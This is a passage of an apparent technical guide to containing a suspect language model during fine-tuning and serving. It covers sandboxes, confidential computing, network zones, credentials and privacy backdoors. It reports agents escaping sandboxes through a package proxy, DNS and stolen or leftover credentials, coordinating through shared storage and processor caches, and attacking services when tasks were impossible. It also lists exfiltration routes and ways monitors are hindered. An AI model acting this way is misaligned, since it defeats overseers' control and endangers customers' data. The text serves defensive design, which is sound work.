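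Firecracker is also unsuitable for this, because Amazon built it without GPU passthrough. Kata can pass GPUs through if the operator pairs it with a different hypervisor. A full virtual machine can use several GPUs. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models across eight linked NVIDIA B200 GPUs inside a single virtual machine. Work that exceeds one machine needs a fast network between hosts, and that network becomes part of the boundary.

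Data can remain on a GPU after a job ends. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits showed that one program could read data that another had left in the local memory of some AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination GPUs, and could recover enough to reconstruct a chatbot's answers. NVIDIA's GPUs did not have that flaw, but other kinds of state can persist. Asad and Grunseid found that earlier jobs could leave an NVIDIA GPU running slowly while appearing fully busy, so they restarted the system before every measurement. A company should also restart the system before moving a GPU from a suspect job to an ordinary one. Memory already in use before a job starts is a sign that someone skipped the restart.

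### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects a job from the host. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that neither the hypervisor nor the host's operating system has, and newer GPUs extend the protection to the card. People often call the protected environment an enclave. The hardware signs a measurement of the software it loaded, which the owner can check before sending any secrets. This procedure is called attestation. NVIDIA says it is typically a single step at start-up that does not slow later requests.

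In a whitepaper, Anthropic says that a confidential inference system can protect users' inputs and outputs, as well as the model itself. A company that rents a server could use such a system to keep its tickets from the cloud provider. Two parties can also use an enclave to keep secrets from each other. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a trial in which outside organisations ran private safety tests on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave. The aim is to keep the developer's weights secret from the auditor and the auditor's tests secret from the developer.

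Despite these protections, a model inside the enclave can still give false answers, misuse its tools and send data over any connection the operator has left open. Attestation confirms which files the machine loaded but, like a signature, does not show that they are free of backdoors. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, concluded in October 2025 that confidential computing is not enough on its own to secure a whole system.

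An enclave can make a suspect model harder to monitor. The host can no longer inspect the job's memory, and Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA disables detailed GPU profiling there by design, so that a profiler cannot leak protected data. The company would have to put its monitoring inside the enclave, where hostile code might interfere with it, or record only the job's inputs and outputs.

The slowdown varies greatly between setups. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that throughput on a single H100 card fell by 17.7% for one model and 21.1% for another. With losses of that size, the company would need roughly a quarter more GPU capacity to handle the same load. On the newer B200 cards, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1–3% for well-configured inference and 10–13% for training on eight cards. They work for Confidential.ai,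 a vendor in this field, and they tested only speed, not whether the protection works.

Most of the difference comes from how often the processor sends instructions to the GPU. In the test, encryption increased the time for each submission from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds, while calculations on the GPU ran at almost normal speed. A simulated step of text generation with 181 separate submissions took 2,644 microseconds without confidential computing and 6,358 with it, or 2.4 times as long. The submissions account for about 2,200 of the extra 3,700 microseconds, so other delays must also have contributed. When the processor recorded the whole sequence once and replayed it with one instruction, a method called CUDA Graphs, the slowdown fell to 4%.

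The same mechanism explains a widely quoted overhead of 33–38% for GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. The figure comes from a technical brief by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank on AI policy. Its test used eight H200 cards and vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies out a model's internal activations while it runs. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) breaks down the measurements. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, whose confidential-computing platform Pour Demain used.

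Their breakdown gives an overhead of 33.4% for GLM-5.1. The 38.3% at the top of the range appears to come from another model, which they do not name. Without the tool, confidential computing slowed GLM-5.1 by only 6.7%. The tool needs to run its own code at each layer, so it turns off CUDA Graphs and makes the processor send every instruction separately. On the unnamed model, turning off CUDA Graphs produced a 33.1% overhead even without the tool.

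The percentages leave out a larger slowdown because both runs they compare had CUDA Graphs off. On the unnamed model, a test that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 seconds with the tool attached and no confidential computing. With both the tool and confidential computing, it took 2.168 seconds, almost five times the original. Recording activations this way is therefore practical for an inspection but slow for daily service. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off CUDA Graphs only for the layers under study, though they have not yet built this. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar audit and describes the underlying hardware as ready for production, but the tools for examining the model as not yet ready.

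### Grading a boundary

People use the word "sandbox" for everything from a single setting in a program to a room of disconnected machines. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026, is meant to make claims about sandboxes comparable. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each layer gets a score for strength. The chief executive of the software company Coder describes this scoring in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*.

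| Strength | How the control works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It does not exist | No restriction |
| 1 | The job can ignore it | A proxy setting that a program may choose not to use |
| 2 | Software enforces it, but an operator could reconfigure it | A proxy as the only permitted exit |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it, and nobody can reverse it once applied | Namespaces, seccomp |
| 4 | The protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox | A microVM, or no network device |

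The *agent sandbox taxonomy* by georgebuilds also scores each layer's granularity from 0 (no control) to 3 (separate rules for each resource).

If several products protect the same layer, the taxonomy counts the strongest. Each threat then requires a minimum score on certain layers. One way to combine the scores into a single grade is

G = min over l in L of ( max over c in C(l) of s(c) )

Here L is the set of layers that matter for a threat, C(l) the controls on layer l, and s(c) the strength of a control. Suppose a job scores 3 for files, 4 for credentials and 2 for the network, so its grade against data theft is 2. Removing the network device would raise the network score to 4 and the grade to 3. Using the maximum makes sense only if the stronger control covers every route that the weaker one covers.

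The taxonomy treats data theft as addressed when files, network and credentials all score at least 2. That threshold looks too low for a suspect model. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models got out through a proxy that was supposed to be their only exit, a network boundary that the TechRadar article scores at about 2.

The scale also reflects the type of control more than its condition. A container can score 3 whether or not its kernel is patched, although SandboxEscapeBench results suggest that patching makes a large difference. Most published product scores are based on documentation rather than hands-on tests.

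Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, a taxonomy from June 2026, pay more attention to evidence. They divide sandboxes into five overlapping types: simulations, digital twins (models linked to a real machine), security test environments, supervised trials under a regulator, and environments for AI agents. They describe any of these as

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

For the company, U is the model under test and E is its surroundings, such as simulated customers. B is the boundary, C is the range of inputs that testers can vary, M is the monitoring, and I is the means of intervening. A is the record of the test, and R is the remaining risk, including untested triggers. The boundary is only one of these eight parts, so a model could run safely inside an excellent boundary and still produce little evidence about how it would treat real customers.

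Singh and colleagues assess the evidence on fifteen dimensions and apply a weakest-link rule, under which a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it depends on. The company can apply this rule to its boundary by noting next to each strength score whether the score rests on documentation, on an inspection of the actual settings and versions, or on a test. If a microVM scores 4 but nobody has checked its configuration, the score applies only to the design, because the company has no evidence yet that it built the microVM that way.

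For any job that might run hostile code, the company requires a compute score of 4 and at least an inspection. This rules out ordinary containers as the outer boundary but allows them as an inner one.

### Boundaries for the customer-support model

The tuning job runs in a full virtual machine on a dedicated host, with two whole GPUs passed through and no network device. It has access to all 20,000 tickets, so an escape or leak could expose every customer in the archive. The job runs only for a limited time, which makes the idle hardware affordable. A container would share the host's kernel, and Firecracker could not provide the GPUs. An offline cluster would protect the tickets a little better, but setting one up for a single adapter would cost more than the extra protection is worth.

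If the company owns the host, it leaves confidential computing off, because it has no outside operator to keep out and wants to see what the job does. If it rents the host, confidential computing would protect the tickets from the provider. A ten-hour run might then take a little over eleven hours, judging by the results for eight B200 cards. When the job ends, the company copies out the adapter and the records it needs, deletes the virtual machine and restarts the host before anyone else uses it.

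The serving job also runs in a full virtual machine with two whole GPUs, but it shares its host with some of the company's other work. It has to run all day, and reserving an eight-GPU machine for it would leave six GPUs idle indefinitely. The company keeps the ticket archive and the payment system off that host, so an escape would not lead straight to them. Inside the virtual machine, the serving software runs in a container without administrator rights, so an attacker who exploited a flaw in that software would at first have only limited access to the virtual machine.

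This is enough while the model only writes text. Once it can look up orders and issue refunds, the framework will also run tool programs for it. Those programs do not need a GPU, so each can run in its own Firecracker microVM, separate from the model and from the company's other tools. Starting a new microVM for every call would add about an eighth of a second and remove anything left over from the previous customer.

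Many servers restart a failed virtual machine automatically, which can hide an attempted escape. In SandboxEscapeBench, models often crashed their sandbox while trying to break out, usually early in the attempt. For either job, the company should save a copy of the failed machine's disk and find out what the job was doing before allowing a restart.

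## Restricting the network, shared services and credentials

A virtual machine protects its host, but it does not stop a job from contacting other machines it can reach over the network. Hostile code could send the tickets out over an ordinary connection without escaping the virtual machine. The company therefore decides separately which connections each job may make, which services it may use and which keys it holds.

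### Zones and permitted flows

Segmentation divides a network into zones and blocks traffic between them, except for approved flows. The company sets up zones for intake, tuning, serving, logs and the control plane. Files moving between zones wait in the quarantine storage. A gateway program in front of the serving zone receives customers' requests and passes them to the model.

| From | To | What may pass | How |
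|---|---|---|---|
| Public hub | Intake | One fixed revision of the model | A single download, after which staff disconnect the machine |
| Intake | Quarantine storage | Converted files | One write; read-only from then on |
| Quarantine storage and ticket archive | Tuning | Weights and tickets | Read-only disks that the control plane attaches before the start |
| Tuning | Quarantine storage | Adapter and training records | An output disk that the control plane collects at the end |
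| Quarantine storage | Serving | Weights and approved adapter | Read-only disk |
| Gateway | Serving | Customers' requests | The gateway opens each connection and the model's reply returns on it |
| Gateway | Logs | Requests, replies and configuration | The gateway can add entries but not change or delete them |
| Control plane | All other zones | Commands to start, configure and stop | No zone can open a connection back |

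The network restricts the direction of each flow as well as its content, so the serving machine can answer the gateway but cannot open a connection of its own. The gateway also writes the log, so hostile code on the serving machine cannot leave out an entry. Logs are in a separate zone from the rest of the control plane because reviewers need to read them every day but do not need to start or reconfigure jobs.

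A firewall rule is enough for a support model, but a stricter operator could enforce a one-way flow with a data diode, a device that physically passes data in only one direction. Erik Vaughan, a cybersecurity entrepreneur whose talk appears in Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty*, recommends diodes for systems such as power grids and waterworks. The US nuclear regulator requires either a diode or complete disconnection for reactor safety systems.

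Data could also leave the tuning zone on the output disk, which is easy to overlook. An adapter for 300 matrices of the size in the example would be about 98 MB, more than twice the size of all the tickets. The control plane should copy out only the files it expects, and check their format and the shapes of their tensors. The tensors' values could still encode customers' data, so the company should keep the adapter as confidential as the tickets.

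### Two firewalls, and rules the job cannot change

A default-deny network allows connections only to destinations on an allow-list. Using a list of forbidden destinations instead fails as soon as a job uses a destination that nobody thought to forbid.

The company enforces the rule with one firewall on the host, where the virtual machine's network device connects, and a separate one at the edge of the zone. The two run different software and have different administrator accounts, and staff maintain their rules separately. Suppose each firewall has a 1% chance in any month of a mistake that lets traffic out. If the mistakes are unrelated, both firewalls will be open in about one month in 10,000. If one script writes the rules for both, a mistake in the script opens them together, and the figure rises to one month in 100.

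Neither firewall can be inside the job's own virtual machine, because anyone with administrator rights there could turn it off. Staff configure a cloud network by sending requests to the provider, which accepts any request with a valid credential, so a job that obtains such a credential can create a new connection that bypasses the firewalls. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on its July 2026 incident that its agents used stolen credentials to create load balancers that could have exposed part of its internal network to the internet. The company should therefore ensure that no credential in any job's zone can change a network rule.

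Small mistakes in these rules have become more dangerous. OpenAI observed that its earlier models would stop at the limits of a sandbox and return to the user, while a newer one often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside it. A model that tries repeatedly may get past a faulty rule that caused no trouble for years because no program tested it.

The firewalls also give early warning. A text-only model doesn't need to open network connections, so even one blocked attempt deserves investigation. An attempt that reaches the outer firewall is more serious, because the inner one should already have blocked it.

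### What an allow-list entry opens

People who write an allow-list usually consider what data could leave through each entry. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) warns that this misses a second danger. The named destination is itself a program with flaws and connections of its own, and a job that takes control of it can use those connections. In the worst case, the reach R of a job j is

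R(j) = A(j) ∪ ⋃ R(s), for every service s in A(j)

Here A(j) is the job's allow-list. R(j) includes everything on that list, everything those services can reach, and so on. If the only entry is a package mirror that can contact the whole internet, R(j) includes the whole internet. If the mirror can contact only two public registries, R(j) contains just the mirror and those two registries, assuming the job cannot take over the registries too.

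The company doesn't need a package mirror, which keeps copies of public software for jobs to install, because it tunes only one model and can install every package in the virtual machine's disk image beforehand. OpenAI's agents got out through a service of this kind in July. For a software firm that builds hundreds of programs a day, GitLab's advice on securing a mirror is good. It suggests blocking the parts a client never needs, such as administration pages, and limiting the mirror's outbound connections to the registries it serves. It also recommends watching for unusual behaviour, which is feasible because normal traffic varies little, with short connections, small downloads and few failed requests. Finally, it recommends securing any internal service that an untrusted job can reach as if that service were exposed to the internet.

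A web cache fetches pages on a job's behalf and keeps copies. The main risk is that it may also forward requests that post messages or create accounts, so the job can change things on outside websites. In May 2026, agents in OpenAI's research environment used the company's web cache to create a repository on Hugging Face, which OpenAI discovered later.

Name resolution, or DNS, is the route out of a network that operators most easily forget. To contact a server by name, a program sends the name to a resolver, which returns the server's numeric address. If the resolver doesn't have the address, it forwards the query to other servers, ending with one that the owner of the name controls. A job can therefore send information to an outsider by including it in a name it looks up, even if the firewall blocks every connection that would follow. A name can have about 250 characters, more than enough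 for a password. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's models got out of an offline environment after the company had misconfigured DNS. The remedy is to use a short, fixed table of names and addresses, with no forwarding. The serving machine connects only to the gateway, so its table has one line, and the tuning machine needs no table.

If the company rents its servers from a cloud provider, it should block every job's access to the provider's metadata service. Any program on a rented server can normally query this service at a special internal address, and the response often includes temporary credentials for whatever the server may do in the cloud account. During the July incident, agents obtained credentials this way from Hugging Face's machines. In case the block fails, the company should also give the servers no permissions in the account.

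### A live proxy, a frozen mirror or no network

Some jobs need material from outside. The operator can provide it through a live proxy, which fetches current content from approved sites, or through a frozen mirror, which holds a fixed copy and has no outward connection. The operator can also remove the network and supply everything on disk.

| | Live proxy | Frozen mirror | No network |
|---|---|---|---|
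| What a job gains by taking it over | Everything the proxy can contact | The copy, and influence over other jobs that use the same mirror | There is nothing to take over |
| Effect on outside sites | Possible | None | None |
| Lost function | Sites not on the list | Fresh content, real accounts and anything nobody copied | Lookups of any kind, live requests and training across several machines |
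| Upkeep | Prompt patches and constant monitoring | A new copy from time to time | Staff prepare a disk for each run |

A frozen mirror is safer than a live proxy only if it cannot reach the internet. Some mirroring products fetch missing items from the internet by default, which makes them live proxies with a cache until an operator turns this off. The operator can check by requesting an item known to be missing from the mirror. The request should fail at once.

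Restricting access carries its own risk when a model can use tools, because it can make a task impossible. On 8 May 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible training task, which referred to files on Google Drive although the job had no internet access. The agent worked on it for a long time and eventually attacked the package service, one of the few things it could reach. OpenAI found a similar pattern in the evaluation behind the July incident. Of the 898 tasks in that evaluation, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other on an improvised message board. The lack of solutions may not explain the whole difference, because difficult tasks also take longer, and agents that worked for longer were more likely to probe their surroundings.

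Before closing a network, an operator should check which of the job's tasks depend on it and, for each one, either supply the missing files or delete the task. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* also recommends testing what an agent does when its task is blocked or a tool fails.

The company's tuning job needs nothing from outside, so it runs without a network. Its serving job needs access only to the gateway. If the support model later has to quote delivery times or product pages, a copy of those pages that staff replace each night would cover most questions. A customer might then get yesterday's delivery estimate, but avoiding a live connection is worth that drawback.

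### Credentials and shared storage

Two jobs without a direct connection can still affect each other through anything both can write to. OpenAI had given many research jobs the same credential so that they could download software from its package service. Agents used it to leave notes for one another, without exploiting any flaw. In July, agents in a later run found keys that earlier agents had left in a shared cache. The keys had remained there after the first job was deleted, and the later agents used them to regain administrator access.

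Shared storage could also give the company misleading test results for its own model. If the tuning job and the later inspection used the same scratch folder, hostile code in the tuning job could replace a file of test questions with easier ones, and the model would pass its release gate. If both jobs also used the same password, nobody could tell from an ordinary log of the folder which one made the change.

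The company can prevent most of this with a few rules:

- Each job gets its own credential, which permits only what that job needs and expires soon after the job should end.
- Inputs are read-only, including weights, tickets, test questions and software.
- No two jobs can write to the same disk, cache, database or queue.
- The control plane collects outputs and checks them before another job reads them.

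With separate credentials, staff can also see which job did something and cut off that job without stopping the others. The extra work is mostly administrative, because staff need a system that issues and cancels credentials automatically. If people do this by hand, they will sooner or later reuse a credential to save time.

Tools make credentials harder to manage. A model that issues refunds needs access to the payment system. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026), Microsoft's account of its Azure SRE Agent, explains that human review limits autonomy, but standing credentials, which are always valid, increase risk. Microsoft moved the control out of the model and into the runtime, the software around it. OpenAI's developer tools similarly keep credentials outside the environment where model-written code runs, according to *OpenAI updates Agents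 SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (Help Net Security, 2026). For its own long-running agents, OpenAI uses trusted control-plane services and gives the agents their own identity.

In the company's case, the refund tool would hold the key, out of the model's reach. For each refund, the tool could obtain a credential that works for one order, is limited to $50 and expires after five minutes. Someone who stole that credential could take at most $50, whereas someone who stole a standing key to the payment system could issue refunds on any order until somebody noticed.

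A short credential lifetime helps only if the job cannot renew the credential at will. A job that can get a new one every five minutes effectively has a permanent credential. The program that issues refund credentials should therefore check, without relying on the model's output, that the customer has logged in and that the order belongs to that customer.

Even with these restrictions, jobs on the same host still share a processor. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI's test agents communicated through a processor's cache. OpenAI responded by having its monitors look for attempts at collaboration. The fine-tuning job avoids this channel because it has a dedicated host.

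### The limits of a bandwidth cap

A cap on the rate of outgoing traffic slows a leak without having to recognise it. The time to send S bytes at r bits per second is

t = 8S / r

| Rate | 64 GB of weights | 40 MB of tickets | 16-character password |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s | 5.9 days | 5.3 minutes | Instant |
| 10 kbit/s | 1.6 years | 8.9 hours | About a hundredth of a second |

At a cap of 1 Mbit/s, stealing 64 GB of private weights would take about six days, which gives the developer time to notice. A thief who compressed the weights to 4 bits each would have only 16 GB to send and could finish in a day and a half. If the cap applies to each job separately, ten jobs could send the full 64 GB in about 14 hours, so the cap should apply to their combined traffic.

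A bandwidth cap works only if the response is faster than the leak. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of monitoring detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the job. In that hour, 450 MB could leave at 1 Mbit/s, which is 0.7% of the weights but eleven times the size of the ticket archive.

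The company cannot solve the problem with a lower cap, because the cap would also block most of the support service's normal replies. To make the tickets take 30 days to leave, the company would have to limit traffic to about 123 bits per second. If the service sends 50,000 replies a day, averaging 300 tokens of about four bytes each, it sends 60 MB a day, or an average of 5,600 bits per second. The cap would let through about one reply in 45.

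A bandwidth cap does even less for this company, because anybody can download its base model from the hub. The company needs to protect its tickets, adapter and credentials, and copying out the adapter would take 13 minutes at 1 Mbit/s. Keeping the ticket archive out of the serving zone and the keys out of the model's reach does far more than any limit on speed. The cap is useful mainly because an unexpected rise in traffic will reach it and raise an alarm.

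### OpenAI's redesigned network and offline web

Before July 2026, OpenAI ran research jobs in containers without direct internet access. Jobs that needed software or web pages used the shared package service and, in some cases, the web cache. OpenAI concluded that blocking direct access was not enough when jobs could reach and exploit shared services, cloud systems or private network links that led outside. On 20 July it temporarily cut off all outgoing traffic from these jobs, and it later removed the package service from the environment.

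The new design restricts outgoing traffic to a small set of approved destinations. Two independent layers enforce this, one at the sandbox and one across the whole cluster. Further controls are meant to stop jobs and compromised services from changing their own network rules or creating new paths. High-risk jobs are not allowed any direct or indirect internet access. They can use only a cached web service, when a specific task requires it. Under the August plan, other research jobs could still get live pages through this service case by case. OpenAI also monitors the connections it allows, including for unusual volumes of data.

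The aim is to leave few or no paths outward even if someone compromises an entire cluster. This standard is demanding, and much of the evidence for it comes from OpenAI itself. Parts of the work were still in progress when OpenAI published the plan in August.

OpenAI says the work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Right after the incident, the company paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited path for code fairly quickly, then had to examine the remaining workloads one at a time. In mid-August, many jobs involving its next model, Astra, were still waiting. Monitoring also requires ongoing extra computing power, equal to roughly 20% of that used by the inference it covers.

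OpenAI has gone further. According to its statement of 23 October, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company has removed live internet access for all frontier models during training. The models instead use what OpenAI calls an "offline world", a very large frozen mirror of the web in which they can learn to browse, search and operate applications. Agents still have browsers and coding tools, but they may communicate only with other authorised agents.

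A model got out of OpenAI's offline web on 20 September, so the cached copy was not enough on its own to contain it. The company paused frontier training and had teams of its own agents look for weaknesses. The agents found no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", but they found previously unknown software flaws and ways out of virtual machines. This does not rule out a route that is hard to use or easy to notice. OpenAI fixed the problems the agents had found, resumed training on 1 October and reserved computing power for continuous tests of this kind.

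Models lose some function under the new arrangement, because a cached page cannot show today's news and a copy of an application may behave differently from the real one. Engadget reports that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", which implies that some evaluations need it. The restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but the company has not defined what would qualify. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* notes that nobody yet knows how well this training will work compared with training on the open web. Anthropic has also begun to restrict internet access for its newest models, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*.

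Critics disagree about how far a developer should go to isolate a model. Vaughan argues that OpenAI's isolation in July was a software setting on a shared cloud computer, not an air gap, meaning a physical separation from other networks. The models got around it through one overlooked service. In remarks to Fortune that UNN relays, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that physical separation would require research teams to work inside data centres in places like Iowa. He was unsure the security gains would justify that burden on a company that did this alone. An OpenAI security engineer, writing anonymously on X, added that training runs need many tools and resources and that thousands of researchers constantly create and change the environments.

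Adler objects to a stricter measure than the one OpenAI adopted. The offline web removes the models' internet access but does not require researchers to move to the data centre. The engineer's point applies to both measures, because any change to an environment can accidentally open a path.

These burdens are much smaller for the company in the example. Its one tuning job uses one machine and a fixed set of files, so disconnecting the job takes little more than leaving out the network device and preparing the disks. The company also has few changes to check. Most of its remaining exposure is in the serving zone, where the gateway must accept requests from anyone who contacts customer support.

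## Fine-tuning inside the boundary

Fine-tuning brings the suspect model and the customers' tickets together for the first time. The job runs without network access, so hostile code cannot send the tickets anywhere during training. But the company will later take the adapter out of the virtual machine and let customers talk to the tuned model. That model may have memorised parts of the tickets, so preparing the data matters as much as isolating the job.

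### The steps of the job

The company makes three passes over its 20,000 tickets in batches of 16, or 3,750 training steps. The run takes about ten hours.

1. **Attach the inputs read-only.** The control plane checks the hashes of the model and the tickets against its records and attaches both as read-only disks.

2. **Fix the code and settings.** The training program and its libraries come on the virtual machine's disk image. One file holds the settings: the adapter's size, the number of passes, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the random seed that determines the order of the tickets. The control plane hashes the image and the file, so staff can later show what they started and repeat it.

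3. **Train without a network.** The job reports its progress as lines of text through a virtual serial port, and staff treat this text as untrusted. The control plane stops the run if it has not finished after 15 hours.

4. **Drop off the checkpoints.** Every 750 steps, or about two hours, the job writes a checkpoint to a blank disk. The control plane detaches the disk, moves the checkpoint to a drop area that the job cannot read, and attaches another blank disk.

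5. **Hash each checkpoint outside the job.** A hash from inside the job would prove little, because hostile code could report any value. The control plane opens the disk in a small disposable virtual machine, since a deliberately malformed disk could exploit a flaw in the software that reads it.

6. **Destroy the environment.** The control plane deletes the virtual machine and its temporary disks, and staff restart the host.

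The job cannot reopen the drop area, because hostile code could then replace a checkpoint after staff had examined it, or leave data there for a later job to find. This also prevents the job from resuming by itself after a crash. The control plane has to start a new virtual machine and attach the last checkpoint as a read-only input, which loses up to two hours of work.

Staff know that a normal run takes ten hours and produces five adapter files of about 98 MB each. An extra file or an unexpected file size needs an explanation before anyone loads the result. So does a run that finishes in one hour, because it has probably skipped most of the data.

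### What the tuned weights can reveal

Any fine-tuned model may memorise some of its training examples. An attacker who controls the base model can make this much worse without access to the tuning job. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, tampered with the weights of pretrained models so that an attacker could later reconstruct individual tuning examples. Another 2024 paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors*, describes a more limited attack, in which the attacker already has a particular record and tries to find out whether the victim trained on it. If the tuning data is a support archive, confirming that a record was used could reveal that a certain person had complained about a certain product.

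Researchers later recovered text from chat models that an attacker could only question from outside. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tampered with four base models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on private sets of 5,000 examples. In the best result under realistic conditions, they recovered 76.3% of the users' questions word for word. They recovered 94.9% from a 32-billion-parameter model when they knew how the questions began. Larger models generally leaked more, and the tampering did not lower the models' general performance.

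At the 76.3% rate, the company would leak the customer's side of about 15,000 tickets. Perfectly isolating the tuning job would not prevent this, because the leak occurs when someone talks to the support model, which any customer can do.

Testing for the problem is difficult. Zhang and colleagues asked a tampered 7-billion-parameter model for its training questions, using different wording from the attacker's trigger. When the trigger was unnatural, the test recovered 6.2% of the questions, compared with 4.6% from an untampered model. The real trigger recovered 35.9%.

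An attacker can also steal secrets through code that comes with a model. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes hostile code that makes the model memorise passwords, access keys and similar secrets during training, which the attacker then recovers by querying the finished model. The company closed this route by deleting its model's custom code at intake.

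### Preparing the tickets

The company first removes secrets from the tickets. A program searches for card numbers, passwords and access keys, and staff cancel any credential that still works, since someone may already have copied it. However, filters miss some secrets. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* cites a 2026 finding by Canadian regulators that sensitive information remained in conversations OpenAI used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite filtering and human review. If 400 of the 20,000 tickets contained a secret and the filter caught 95% of those, 20 tickets would still contain one.

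The next step is to replace customers' personal details with invented ones. The model has to learn how to answer a complaint about a late parcel, but it doesn't need the real customer's name, address or order number. A program can swap each for an invented one of the same form, and use the same replacement throughout a ticket so that the conversation still makes sense. Other details can still identify people, such as an unusual complaint in a small town. Staff should leave out tickets about health or other sensitive matters unless the model needs them.

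The company can also train the model to predict only the replies, since those are all a support model has to write. Zhang and colleagues trace the leak to a default in several popular training programs, which teach the model to predict the user's questions as well. Training on replies alone should prevent most of the leak they measured, though some customer details could still leak because staff often repeat them when they answer.

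Differential privacy is a more formal protection. It adds noise during training so that no single ticket has much influence on the result. In mathematical terms, a training procedure T satisfies it if

P(T(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(T(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for any two sets of tickets D and D′ that differ by one ticket, and any set S of possible results. A small ε means strong protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. At ε = 1, including a ticket can make a given result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. At ε = 8, the factor is nearly 3,000.

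Developers sometimes accept a large ε because practical attacks on honest models extract much less than the formula permits. Feng and Tramèr found that attacks on a tampered model can come close to that limit, so a large ε is unsafe when the model is suspect. Lowering ε reduces the model's quality. Zhang and colleagues report that differential privacy reduced the leak but often made the model substantially less useful. Removing and replacing details is a better first measure for the company.

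None of this makes the adapter safe to publish. The company gives the adapter and the four unused checkpoints the same access rules and deletion date as the tickets, since they were trained on that data. If a customer asks the company to delete a ticket, deleting it from the archive does not remove anything the adapter memorised from it, so the company may have to train a new adapter.

### An adapter or full fine-tuning

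In practice, LoRA scales the product of its two thin matrices before adding it to the original weights:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B, which is 16 here, and the setting α controls the size of the change. The company has to record α because the same adapter file gives a different model if α changes.

| | Adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers that training adjusts | About 49 million | 32 billion |
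| Size of the result | 98 MB | 64 GB |
| GPU memory, before working data | About 65 GB | About 512 GB |
| Undoing the change | Remove the adapter | Return to a stored copy of the base |
| Comparing with the base | The base's hash still matches, and the adapter contains every change | Subtract one 64 GB model from the other |
| Testing the change alone | Switch the adapter on and off | Run two complete models |

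The memory figure for full fine-tuning assumes the usual optimizer, the program that turns errors into weight changes. This optimizer needs about 16 bytes per trained weight, mostly to store a higher-precision copy of the weight and running averages.

An adapter is the better choice for a suspect model if the company keeps it as a separate file. Many operators merge the adapter into the base weights to serve the model slightly faster. Merging produces a new 64 GB model whose hash matches nothing in the intake record, and it removes most of the advantages in the table. The company loses little quality by using an adapter because 20,000 tickets is a small training set. Schulman and colleagues found in 2025 that LoRA can match full fine-tuning when the data does not exceed the adapter's capacity.

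Undoing the tuning has limited value here because removing the adapter removes anything the tickets taught the model but leaves a base that the company never trusted. Isolating the change in an adapter also does not show what the change does. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested a detector that analyses the difference between tuned and base weights. The detector caught every backdoor but also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on one benchmark and 100% on another.

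### One machine or several

The adapter job fits on two GPUs in one machine. Full fine-tuning of the same model would barely fit on eight 80 GB cards, and a larger model or longer texts would require a second machine. Training across machines needs a fast network, since the GPUs exchange data at every step.

Ordinary network traffic passes through the operating system's kernel, which splits a program's data into packets, applies the firewall's rules and sends the packets to the network card. Monitoring software on the host can count, record or block packets along the way.

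Training clusters often use remote direct memory access, or RDMA, to avoid this work. The program registers an area of memory with the network card once, at the start. The card then copies data directly into the other machine's memory. The kernel does not handle the individual transfers, so the host's firewall does not check them and ordinary packet monitors do not record them. If the operator gives a virtual machine direct control of the network card, the host can monitor even less of the traffic.

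A transfer can also finish too quickly for an alarm to help. At 400 gigabits a second, a common speed for such networks, copying 64 GB takes about 1.3 seconds, and copying the 40 MB of tickets would take less than a thousandth of a second.

An operator that needs several machines therefore has to enforce its rules outside them. The switch that connects the machines can restrict each job to its own partition, and the fast network should have no link to any other network. Counters on the switch still show how much each machine sends and to which neighbour. A training job's traffic is regular, so a long transfer between steps would stand out, but a few megabytes hidden in the normal exchange would not.

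The operator should also treat all the machines as one environment, because hostile code that controls one can probably reach the memory the others have opened to it. All of them should run only this job, and staff should reinstall or restart them all at the end. The company avoids these problems by training an adapter on one host.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

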